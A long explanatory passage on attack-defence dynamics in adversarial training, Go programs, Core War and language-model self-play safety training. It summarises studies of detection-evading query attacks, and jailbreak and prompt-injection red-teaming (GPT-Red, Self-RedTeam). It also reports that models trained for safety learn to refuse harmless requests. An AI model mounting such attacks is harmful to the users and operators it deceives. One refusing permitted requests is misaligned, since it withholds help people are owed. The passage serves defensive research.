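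Computing a fresh attack at every step removes the lag that causes a cycle, as it did in the product game. A defender who moved smoothly downhill on one function could never return to an earlier point, because the function would have to rise again on the way back. Real training takes finite steps on random batches, so it can jitter, but nothing drives it round a loop. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) describes some methods that use less compute and update the attack and the network together for several passes over one batch, though even then the attack depends only on recent updates.

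Finite steps do cause one kind of oscillation, in the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and each step overshoots by more than the last. In ordinary training, the largest curvature, called sharpness, typically rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around that level. Feng and Paudice found that in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with four kinds of network, sharpness instead rose at first and then oscillated with a falling trend. When they replaced the attacks with small random changes to the images, the ordinary pattern returned, so the constant change in the training data does not explain the difference.

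They have no general explanation for the fall, though they proved that something similar happens in a model with two parameters. An oscillation in sharpness is different from a cycle in robustness, because the defender can overshoot from one side of a valley to the other without any old attack working again.

### Convergence proofs for wide networks

The worst-case loss of a deep network has a complicated shape, so gradient descent could end far from a robust network. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that this does not happen if each layer has enough units. In a very wide network, each parameter has to move only slightly from its random starting value to fit the data, and over such short distances the output is almost linear in the parameters. A standard argument from online learning then limits the loss,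 even if the attacks change arbitrarily from step to step.

The theorem guarantees that at least one network reached during training has a loss against the training attack within a chosen error of a benchmark. The benchmark is the best worst-case loss that any network near the starting point can achieve. For deep networks, the proof also adds a step that pulls parameters back if they move too far from where they started. The required width grows with the sixteenth power of the number of layers and the seventh power of one over the error. Halving the error therefore multiplies the width by 128, and doubling the number of layers multiplies it by 65,536. Gao and colleagues' proof that a robust network exists near the starting point generally requires a width exponential in the number of inputs, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

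Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential for two-layer networks by assuming that the training examples are well separated. Every image is scaled to length 1, D is the smallest distance between any two images, and r is the distance the attacker can move each one. The required width is then polynomial in (n/e)^(1/γ), where n is the number of examples, e is the error and γ is at most D(D − 2r). With r = 0.05, the exponent 1/γ is about 1.1 if all examples are at least 1 apart, but 50 if two of them are 0.2 apart. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances for 500 CIFAR-10 images and found that very few were close together.

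In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) prove guarantees that hold for networks of any width, but they assume that a linear classifier can separate the two labels by a margin larger than the attacker's budget. The number of training steps grows with the inverse square of the gap between margin and budget, so halving the gap quadruples the steps. They acknowledge that such data do not require a neural network. They also change the loss that the attacker maximises, because a high value of the usual loss does not guarantee a misclassification.

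Zhang and colleagues prove a low-regret guarantee, which concerns the average loss over all rounds. Such a guarantee is more informative here than in matching pennies, where it couldn't be used to tell whether play had settled, because here the loss can't be negative. If the loss averages 0.01, it can exceed 0.1 in at most a tenth of the rounds. The parameters may keep changing, but in nearly all rounds the network resists the training attack.

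More seriously, the bounds of Gao and Zhang cover only the attack used in training. The theorem of Gao and colleagues allows any attack rule, even one that leaves every image unchanged. With that rule, the theorem guarantees only that the network learns the clean images. A network can therefore converge as the theorem predicts and still have no defence against a better attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

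This occurs in practice when people try to save computing time. Seven steps of PGD need seven extra gradient calculations per batch. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one, because it moves every pixel by the full ε at once. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named a sudden failure of FGSM training "catastrophic overfitting". The network still resists FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD drops to 0, even on its training images.

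In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed at around epoch 13 (the 13th pass through the training images), just as accuracy under the one-step attack jumped. The same happened with a different one-step attack.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the event in much more detail. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent within one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Most of the fall took place between two of these saved versions:

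| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means that the two attacks changed the image in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions were perpendicular. The one-step attack had stopped working, so the network was in effect training on harmless images, which probably explains why its accuracy on clean images rose. Testing with three-step PGD was also misleading, as it gave a robust accuracy of 86 per cent after the collapse.

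A network can defeat a one-step attack such as FGSM without becoming robust. Suppose the loss rises as the attack moves away from the image, peaks halfway to the edge of the permitted range and then falls. FGSM follows the initial slope, jumps to the edge and lands where the loss is low. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak. Researchers call this kind of false robustness gradient masking, because the damaging images still exist but the gradient no longer points to them.

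FGSM's changes to an image can also reveal the correct label, because the attack uses that label to calculate them. Mądry and colleagues observed that a network can learn to recognise the small set of patterns that result. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these patterns to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden rule by which a particular mark on an image determines the label. It reports that methods for removing backdoors, such as retraining or resetting some of the parameters, also reduce catastrophic overfitting. Similarly, in the linear game, a full shift by the attacker turned a weak feature into a stronger one that pointed the other way.

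Pan also examined why training does not undo the damage. For 12 moments before and after the collapse, Pan moved in a straight line from an average of recent parameters to the current ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5 per cent along every path, but PGD accuracy fell by 69 to 77 per cent on the paths after the collapse. Reducing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the network back towards robustness. In a predator-prey cycle, foxes recover when rabbits become plentiful. Here the network has become easy to attack, but the one-step attack can no longer exploit it.

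A network can recover from collapse if the attack becomes effective again. Li and colleagues ran FGSM training with random starting points 25 times, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. In shorter runs of 30 epochs, some networks appeared never to collapse. But when Li and colleagues tested one of these every 10 batches instead of once per epoch, they saw that it had also collapsed and then recovered within a few batches. They then removed the random starting points and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped suddenly. In one run, accuracy dropped this way several times, but the network ended up robust. Collapses were much rarer when they combined random starting points with the temporary switches to PGD.

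These episodes are the closest that image classifier training comes to a cycle, as the network repeatedly loses its robustness and regains it. But each recovery depends on a lucky random start or on a program that monitors the network with a stronger attack. Li and colleagues report no regular interval between collapses. In one run where the random starts failed, the network never recovered.

Pan resets the parameters to their running average when robust accuracy falls. With this change, a method that had collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10 no longer collapsed. Pan reports that its 50.45 per cent accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, is the best result for a fast method. Pan argues that the parameters drift at random and that averaging cancels the drift. But the formal argument relies on two conflicting assumptions, that the drift has a stable size and that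 it keeps growing. If the drift grows like a random walk, averaging over the run only reduces it, to about 58 per cent of its size.

A simpler explanation is that the average responds slowly. Each batch contributes 0.05 per cent to it, and the collapse took about 75 batches, so the parameters from those batches make up less than 4 per cent of the average. In published runs of other methods, the average also collapsed in 4 of 11 cases, 6 to 24 epochs later. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where, according to Pan, the drift has a persistent direction and moves the average too.

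### Robust overfitting

Training with PGD usually avoids the sudden collapse, but robustness can still decline slowly. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described this decline, now called robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images, but on test images it peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the defender's steps) and then falls. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the peak is typically a little above 50 per cent, and further training lowers accuracy by several percentage points. Li and colleagues cite the finding that stopping at the peak does as well as almost all the refinements of PGD training that had appeared by then.

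*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* explains the decline as an imbalance between attacker and defender. A lower learning rate lets the defender fit the attacked training images more precisely, while the attack stays as strong as before. The defender can then memorise features that work on those images but fail on new ones. This explanation fits the timing of the peak. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the decline to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. It finds that a network loses almost all such features during catastrophic overfitting, so the two failures may have a common element, although one is sudden and the other gradual.

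Another proposal, from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023), changes the attacker's objective. The defender still minimises the usual loss, but the attacker looks directly for misclassifications. With three or more labels, an attacker who maximises the loss instead can miss an attack that would work. Suppose one attack gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each. The usual loss, minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, is 0.92, but the network still classifies the image correctly. Another attack gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.50. The loss is only 0.80, but the network misclassifies the image. An attacker who maximises the loss would choose the first attack and fail.

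Robey and colleagues instead try each wrong label in turn and maximise its lead over the correct one. Cevher presents training curves in which robust overfitting appears with PGD but not with this attack. This is consistent with an imbalance, because the new attacker wastes less of its budget. But an imbalance may not be the whole explanation, since the new attack also changes which images the defender learns from.

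Robust overfitting is not periodic either. Robustness rises to a peak and then falls, and under each of these explanations, further training on the same images would not restore it. The timing of the peak depends on when the researchers cut the learning rate. If they raised and lowered the rate repeatedly, robustness might rise and fall with it, but their schedule would determine the timing, as the nutrient pulses did for the rotifers.

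### Published defences and later attacks

Research groups can read about each other's defences and design adaptive attacks, which are built for a specific defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a single conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. According to Gao and colleagues, Athalye's group found that only PGD training held up against carefully designed attacks. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, although their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

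Gradient masking has returned repeatedly, and catastrophic overfitting shows that training can produce it by accident. This recurrence is not strategy cycling, because masking fails each time someone tests it with a suitable attack.

PGD training has lasted much better. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had 45.8 per cent accuracy under their own strongest attack. AutoAttack, which came out in 2020, reduces that to about 44 per cent. In this one cross-generation comparison, the later attacks gained very little.

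RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 per pixel, the best accuracy under attack rose from 44 per cent to about 60 per cent for networks published in 2019, 66 per cent for 2020, 71 per cent for 2023 and 74 per cent for 2024. Much of the gain came from larger networks and extra training images, including synthetic ones, while the basic min-max approach stayed the same.

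The best recorded score has risen without oscillating, though more slowly since 2020. This is partly built into a list of best results, since a worse network does not replace a better one and the top score can fall only if someone finds a stronger attack on the leading entry. The test also keeps the attack and its budget almost fixed, so the ranking measures progress against one kind of attacker and can't show whether attacks and defences cycle elsewhere.

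Brian Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that accuracy under attack would plateau at around 90 per cent, even for much larger networks. They estimated a similar limit for people, because some of the permitted changes make an image stop looking like its original label.

Attacks and defences have followed each other faster when the defences react to the attacker. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) studied attackers who can see only the label that a model returns. The attacker starts with an image that gets the wrong label and gradually moves it towards the image they want misclassified, checking at each step that the label is still wrong. This takes many similar queries, which a defence can detect. A defence from 2020 recorded each user's queries. Blacklight, from 2022,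 looked for similar queries regardless of who sent them. A year later, an attack called OARS used Blacklight's rejections as feedback and adjusted its queries until they got through.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then built a defence that deprives OARS of feedback by not openly rejecting queries, and they report that it fully withstands OARS. They also trained an attacker by trial and error to both improve its attack and avoid detection, and it bypassed Blacklight even without the rejections. They conclude that adaptive attacks will get round any defence with fixed rules, so the defence has to adapt too.

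Each step beats the one before it, but comparing only neighbouring steps can't show whether the sequence is escalating or cycling. A defence tuned to catch attackers who learn from rejections might miss the simple repeated queries that the 2020 defence was built to stop. Only testing every attack against every defence, including the oldest attacks against the newest defence, could show which is happening.

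## Repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go and Core War

In the board game Go, researchers tested every attacker against the defenders from every round. Both sides kept beating all their earlier opponents, but the last defender still lost to new attacks. In Core War, a contest between small computer programs, another group varied how many past opponents each new program had to face. When new programs faced more of them, there were far fewer rock-paper-scissors loops in which old programs beat newer ones.

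### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, a free Go program that is far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, and each step of the search is called a visit. More visits make it stronger, and 64 are enough for a 2023 version to outplay the best humans.

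In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network to predict the next move but had no access to the network's parameters. It won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it loses to human amateurs. The attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This is called the cyclic attack because of the ring's shape, not because of any cycle over time.

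KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a cause in the discussion of the blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. It could count a group's liberties by having each stone add its own to the total arriving from one side and pass the result on. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so the network counts some liberties two or three times and the group looks safer than it is. Wu estimated that large rings like this occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the faulty method would nearly always have worked in training. Editing the position to break the ring also tends to remove the error.

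### Nine rounds and a grid of results

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness by training attackers and defenders in turn. Defender 0 was the 2022 version of KataGo, and attacker 0 was the original cyclic attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off, and then trained the attacker against the improved defender.

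The defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its ordinary skill. It learned from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the attacker, so games against the attacker supplied about a tenth of the data. The training made the defender slightly weaker at normal Go. At 4,096 visits, defender 9 lost 66 per cent of its games to the KataGo it had started from, though it was still well above human level.

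Tseng and colleagues then played all the attackers against all the defenders. Each attacker usually beats the defender it was trained to beat if that defender uses 16 visits or fewer. Each defender usually beats the attacker it has just trained against if it uses at least 16 visits. Both attackers and defenders also generally beat opponents from all earlier rounds, which is the pattern of escalation that Buckling and Rainey found in bacteria and phages. If the strategies had been cycling, some early attack would have started to work again by round 7 or 8, and none did.

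Attackers 5, 6 and 8 did badly even against the defenders they had trained on when those defenders used 16 or more visits. Attacker 9, which trained for longer than most, beat every defender in the series, even at 4,096 visits, so anyone who had stopped after round 8 might have wrongly concluded that the defence was winning. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that defenders 5, 6 and 8 were no more robust than the last defender, and that the attackers of those rounds had got stuck improving a mediocre attack.

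Training on old games probably helped the defenders keep their earlier defences. KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent data, and the defenders' window was large enough to hold the games from every previous round. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it helped. The attackers had a smaller window, so the data from one round always dropped out during the next. New attackers still beat old defenders, which is less surprising because the old defenders had never trained against the new attacks. Nobody has repeated the nine rounds with a smaller window for the defenders, so it is unknown whether they would have lost their earlier defences and become vulnerable to old attacks again.

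A commenter on Wu's explanation had predicted this. If the network could not recognise rings in general, it might learn to guard against them in the top left corner, and the attacker would move to the top right. The network would then learn to guard that corner and forget the first, and the cycle would continue indefinitely. The prediction was partly right, because the attackers did keep changing the position and size of the ring and of the group inside it. Attacker 2 built a very large inner group, attackers 4 to 6 built small ones, and attacker 9 built a nearly minimal one in the shape of a diamond. Defender 9 beat attackers 4 to 6 but lost to attacker 9, so the later attack was more than a repeat of the earlier ones, although the return of small inner groups might have looked like a cycle from the games alone.

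### New attacks on the last defender

Attacker 9 won 59 per cent of games against defender 9 at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536, a very deep search. No defender was trained against attacker 9 afterwards. Training attacker 9 took 26 per cent as much computing power as training defender 9.

To imitate an outsider, Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had never played against defenders 1 to 8. It started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the ring. It found a ring of its own and won 81 per cent of games against defender 9 at 512 visits, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. Another new attacker, which starts by passing for several moves, won 91 per cent. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, says that changing one of KataGo's default settings defeats this attacker, but that training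 with the other setting would probably have produced a different attacker.

Deeper search gave much better protection. At 4,096 visits, the two new attackers won only 4 and 5 per cent of games, whereas the original attack had won 97 per cent against KataGo without adversarial training. The nine rounds made the defender harder to beat, but it is hard to say how much. Both new attackers had stopped improving when their training ended, but the original attacker had also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at deep search. In the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a member of the team recalls that they considered cancelling a training run and left it going only because they had idle processors, and that the attacker started winning a few days later.

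The figures of 26 and 5 per cent understate how much compute attacking took relative to defending within the experiment. Defender 9's total of about 28,300 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) includes 21,700 for the original KataGo and over 6,300 for the attackers it trained against. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, or 18 times as much. So an attacker can beat KataGo with a fraction of the compute used to build it, but finding each attack takes far more compute than stopping it once it is known. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to produce many different attacks with less compute, since a shortage of attacks to train on held their defender back.

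They also tested the defenders against an attacker from outside the series, which had trained against a later version of KataGo. The defenders improved against it from defender 0 to defender 4, then stopped improving. The attacker won only 5 per cent of games against defender 9. In Simione and Nolfi's terms, the defenders made steady historical progress (against opponents from their own past) and some global progress (against opponents they had never met). The global progress seems to have ended after about four rounds, although the results against past opponents continued to look like escalation until the ninth.

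### Why the defences generalised so little

A human who has seen one cyclic attack can stop them all by capturing the inner group before the attacker surrounds the ring. KataGo had thousands of games to learn this defence from, but still failed when the shape changed.

If Wu was right that convolutions make rings hard to evaluate, a network without them might defend better. Larger convolutions, in which each layer covers more of the board, had not helped in earlier tests. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. With 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals, but it lost 78 per cent of its games to a cyclic attacker trained against it. Even the original attacker, which had never been trained against such a network, beat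 it occasionally.

They also built a position with a ring on a small 11 by 11 board. The transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 80 per cent, although Black was winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2 per cent. So the mistake does not require convolutions. The result is still consistent with the other half of Wu's explanation, because the transformer also learned from games against itself, in which large rings are rare and the opponent may never try to build one.

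A likely reason the defence stayed narrow is that the attackers' games were too similar. Rarity cannot explain it once attackers supplied 18 per cent of the games. Each round had a single attacker, which built much the same shape repeatedly, and training stopped soon after the defender had learned to beat it. The defender could win by recognising that shape, without learning to count liberties correctly in every ring. Tseng and colleagues name two main gaps, the lack of diversity in training and how inefficiently the defences generalised.

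### The patches to KataGo

Wu has been training KataGo against the cyclic attack since December 2022. At first, 0.08 per cent of its games against itself started from positions with a ring already on the board, and this later rose to a few tenths of a per cent as players found other examples. The original attacker soon stopped working. Wang's group and later Tseng's then trained new attackers against successive versions:

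| Version of KataGo | New attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the patches | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

The rise after May 2023 came from a better attacker and does not mean that the patches made KataGo worse. The attacker from the last row also beat the December 2023 version more often than the attacker trained specifically against that version (35 per cent of games compared with 27 per cent, at 65,536 visits), and it needed much less additional training. Its ring was larger than those before it. A human expert, Kellin Pelrine, copied the attack and beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

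The December 2023 version also had a weakness unrelated to rings. An attacker could trick it into giving away two stones, then use the rule against repeating a position to stop it from taking a stone back. This "gift attack" won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the latest cyclic one to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. The large-ring attack then beat the patched version.

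A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* had compared Wu's patches to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge. Each patch did leave room for another ring, but the patched attacks have mostly kept failing while KataGo continues to train against them.

Later work has done little to settle whether Go programs can become robust. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues report that it is more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to some positions with rings. KataGo released transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes them as significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights, but its comparison covers ordinary play.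 No test of the new networks against trained attackers has turned up, and their greater strength is weak evidence of robustness because superhuman Go programs have lost to amateurs' tactics.

### Keeping an archive of old opponents

KataGo's defenders had a large window by accident, but researchers in artificial evolution deliberately adopted a similar remedy to stop competing programs from returning to abandoned strategies. In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame", which stores the best player of each generation and tests new players against a sample of those stored. An old strategy can then return only if it works against the opponents that had beaten it.

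In 1998 Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano described why strategies might cycle in experiments where one small robot learned to chase and another to flee. They argued that a robot may do better with a simple strategy that suits its current opponent and is easy to change than with a complicated one that works against many opponents. Hall and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for the slowing arms race between bacteria and phages.

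A small example shows how memory changes this. Suppose rock, paper and scissors are three programs, each beats its usual victim by 3 points, and a fourth program beats all three by 2. A player who considers only the latest opponent will go from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock. This player never chooses the fourth program, because one of the other three always wins by more. A player who remembers the last two opponents will choose it after rock and paper, since it scores 4 points against the pair, while paper scores 3 and scissors 0. Nothing beats the fourth program, so the cycle ends.

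Without the fourth program, a longer memory could not produce a winner, because rock, paper and scissors each score 0 against an archive with equal numbers of all three. An archive can therefore end a cycle only if a good all-round strategy exists and the learner can find it. Such a strategy exists in Go, at least against rings, since human players use it. The defenders' old games kept them from losing defences they already had, but did not lead them to the general defence.

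### Programs that fight in shared memory

Researchers can vary the length of memory directly in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write small programs, called warriors, which share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. The last warrior still running wins. A warrior can run any cell as an instruction, read it as data or overwrite it, so it can attack by overwriting its opponent's code with an instruction that stops whatever runs it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and some search for the opponent before striking.

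Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors. Their method starts with one warrior and adds a new champion each round. The language model receives a description of the programming language and an existing warrior, and rewrites the warrior to try to improve it. A simulator then runs the new version in the same memory as earlier champions and scores it. A battle between N warriors has N points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors still alive at each moment share that moment's points equally. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

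The search sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use, and keeps the best of each kind, because a mediocre warrior of an unusual kind may lead to a very good one. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, the results got worse, especially in later rounds. At the end of a round, the best warrior becomes the new champion and stays unchanged.

They ran the method from 96 human-written starting warriors and varied K, the maximum number of recent champions each new warrior had to fight. To measure cycling, they counted sets of three champions in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, as in rock-paper-scissors. Increasing K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of these loops by 77 per cent.

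The count measures how far a series of champions departs from escalation. If every new champion beat all the earlier ones, there would be no loops, because any loop contains a champion that beats a newer one. The count does not show whether strategies came back in a regular order. It should also be compared with chance, since a quarter of all sets of three would form loops if coin tosses decided every duel. With ten or more champions, at most a third of the sets can form loops. A fall of 77 per cent therefore means that, with K = 10, fewer than 8 per cent of the sets formed loops.

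Some of the reduction in loops follows from the method, because a warrior evolved against ten old champions should be better at beating old champions. Loops could still remain because all the warriors fought at once during training, and a warrior that does well in a group fight may lose to one of the same opponents one-on-one.

Reusing old champions may also have encouraged cycling in these runs. Whatever the value of K, every round's search started with all previous champions among its candidates. With K = 1, if an old champion could beat the latest one, the search had a winning answer before it began. Kumar and colleagues did not vary the use of old champions as candidates separately from their use as opponents, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of the loops at K = 1 came from having old champions as candidates. Somebody who keeps a library of old attacks but trains the defence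 only on the newest would be in a similar position.

### Convergence across independent runs

Kumar and colleagues also asked whether runs with different starting warriors converged. They described each champion's behaviour by its scores in duels with 317 human-written warriors. With each round, the champions of different runs behaved more alike, and behaviour within each run changed less. Their code did not become more alike, so the runs were finding different programs that behaved similarly.

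The slowdown within a run was partly to be expected, because adding a tenth opponent changes the task much less than adding a second. The greater similarity between runs is more surprising, because the runs had different starting warriors and different lists of champions. It suggests that Core War has a good all-round strategy that different runs tend to move towards.

This convergence was weak and visible only when they pooled many runs. Their fitted curves are logarithmic, so each further reduction of the same size takes many times as many rounds as the last. If the differences between runs shrank by a quarter of their original size in the first 10 rounds, they would halve by round 100 and disappear only at round 10,000. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect a run of practical length to settle completely.

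The champions improved against opponents they had not trained on. When the search ran for a single round against one human warrior, the program it produced beat or tied with only 28 per cent of human warriors on average. Over several rounds, that average rose for every value of K, including K = 1. One of the best warriors beat 80 per cent outright. Simione and Nolfi had not found this kind of global progress over the long term in earlier experiments, though most of those experiments ran for far more rounds.

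But the human warriors were written before the champions existed, so they are a milder test than the fresh attackers in Go. In the single-round experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 human warriors, and the resulting specialists together beat 89 per cent of them. A similar search against the last champion of a long run would probably find a program that beats it, even if that champion has learned to beat most existing warriors.

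## Language models trained to attack and defend against each other

In the Core War experiments, a language model wrote the programs that fought each other. Several groups have since trained language models against each other directly, which researchers call self-play. One model writes attacks while another learns to withstand them, and both keep improving. Some of the attacks are jailbreaks, messages that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Others are prompt injections, instructions from someone with no authority to give them, often hidden in a web page or email that the model reads during a task.

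Attack success rises and falls when language models are trained to attack and defend against each other. The published tests show little sign that old attacks return, but in several projects the attacker ended up producing attacks that were much alike.

### Two roles and two rewards

In a typical jailbreak exercise, the attacker rewrites a harmful request, and the defender replies to the new version without seeing the original. A judge, usually another language model, scores the exchange. Reinforcement learning then updates the attacker and defender, making outputs that earned a high reward more likely.

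Many of these projects use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model produces several outputs for the same input, and the method compares each reward r with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

If one of eight attacks succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attack has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical, so the attacker learns nothing and stops changing, whereas foxes without rabbits die out. Low, flat attack success may therefore mean only that the attacker has nothing left to learn from.

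A defender that earned rewards only for harmless replies could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, therefore also give the attacker harmless requests to disguise as suspicious ones. Their system, Self-RedTeam, rewards the defender for harmless replies, and separately for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It subtracts the same amounts for mistakes, and the attacker receives the opposite of both rewards. If each reward is worth 1 and half the requests are harmful, the defender's scores are:

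| What the defender does | Harmful request | Harmless request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers everything | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler scale: −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful reply.

Models learn to refuse too much. Liu and colleagues tested an existing defence, LLM-LAT, on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Harmful replies almost disappeared, but in a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the share the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

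Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, trained one defender by self-play and another on plain harmful requests with no attacker. Self-play kept the model useful. The model answered 99 per cent of harmless but suspiciously worded requests before training and 97 per cent after self-play, but only 50 per cent after training without an attacker. However, 20 per cent of attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded against the self-play defender, compared with 13 per cent against the other.

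### A defender that moves second

Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. They assume that a refusal scores 0 and an unsafe reply scores less. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If it replied unsafely to some prompt, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time, so the pair would not be in equilibrium.

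The theorem does not show that training reaches equilibrium, and it allows a useless defender. If the attacker sends only prompts for which refusal is the best reply, a defender that refuses everything is also in equilibrium. Wen and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They also assume that a safe reply is always available, so safety follows almost by definition.

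The order of moves gives a better reason to expect less cycling than in matching pennies. In that game, the filter had to choose its guard before it knew which trick the spammer would use, so its best choice depended on the spammer's habits. A language model reads the prompt before replying, so in principle it could have a good reply to every prompt and would not need to change when the attacker did. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds that its game, AdvGame, has a single equilibrium.

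Paulus and colleagues overlook that a chemistry student and a poisoner can send exactly the same words. The best reply to those words depends on what share of the senders are poisoners, which depends on what attackers do. In their solution, the reply can depend on the original request, which the defender cannot see.

Real models also use the same parameters for every reply, so training a defender only against current attacks could make it vulnerable to older ones again, as could happen with a botnet detector.

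### GPT-Red and its dips

In July 2026 OpenAI published its work on GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, mainly with prompt injections. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that training the model took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent main models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

In each exercise, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as searching documents or writing code. The attacker can change a limited part of what the defender reads, such as one search result. It can test an attack on the defender and revise it based on the response before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if that version achieves its goal within the rules. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and completes its original task, so it can't win by refusing to work.

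Wallace and colleagues studied self-play in smaller experiments, using tasks in which a message is meant to override higher-priority instructions. The attack success rate fell each time the defender learned to stop a strategy and recovered as the attacker found another. Meanwhile, the defender's robustness to attacks held out of training rose roughly steadily. It rose faster and ended higher than when defenders trained against attackers that did not learn.

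The attacker's success rate alone could easily look like a predator-prey cycle. Plotting it against the defender's success rate would not help, because the two add up to 100 per cent, so one always peaks when the other is lowest, whatever causes the changes. Checking for a cycle requires a second quantity that can vary independently, such as the defender's robustness to a fixed set of attacks.

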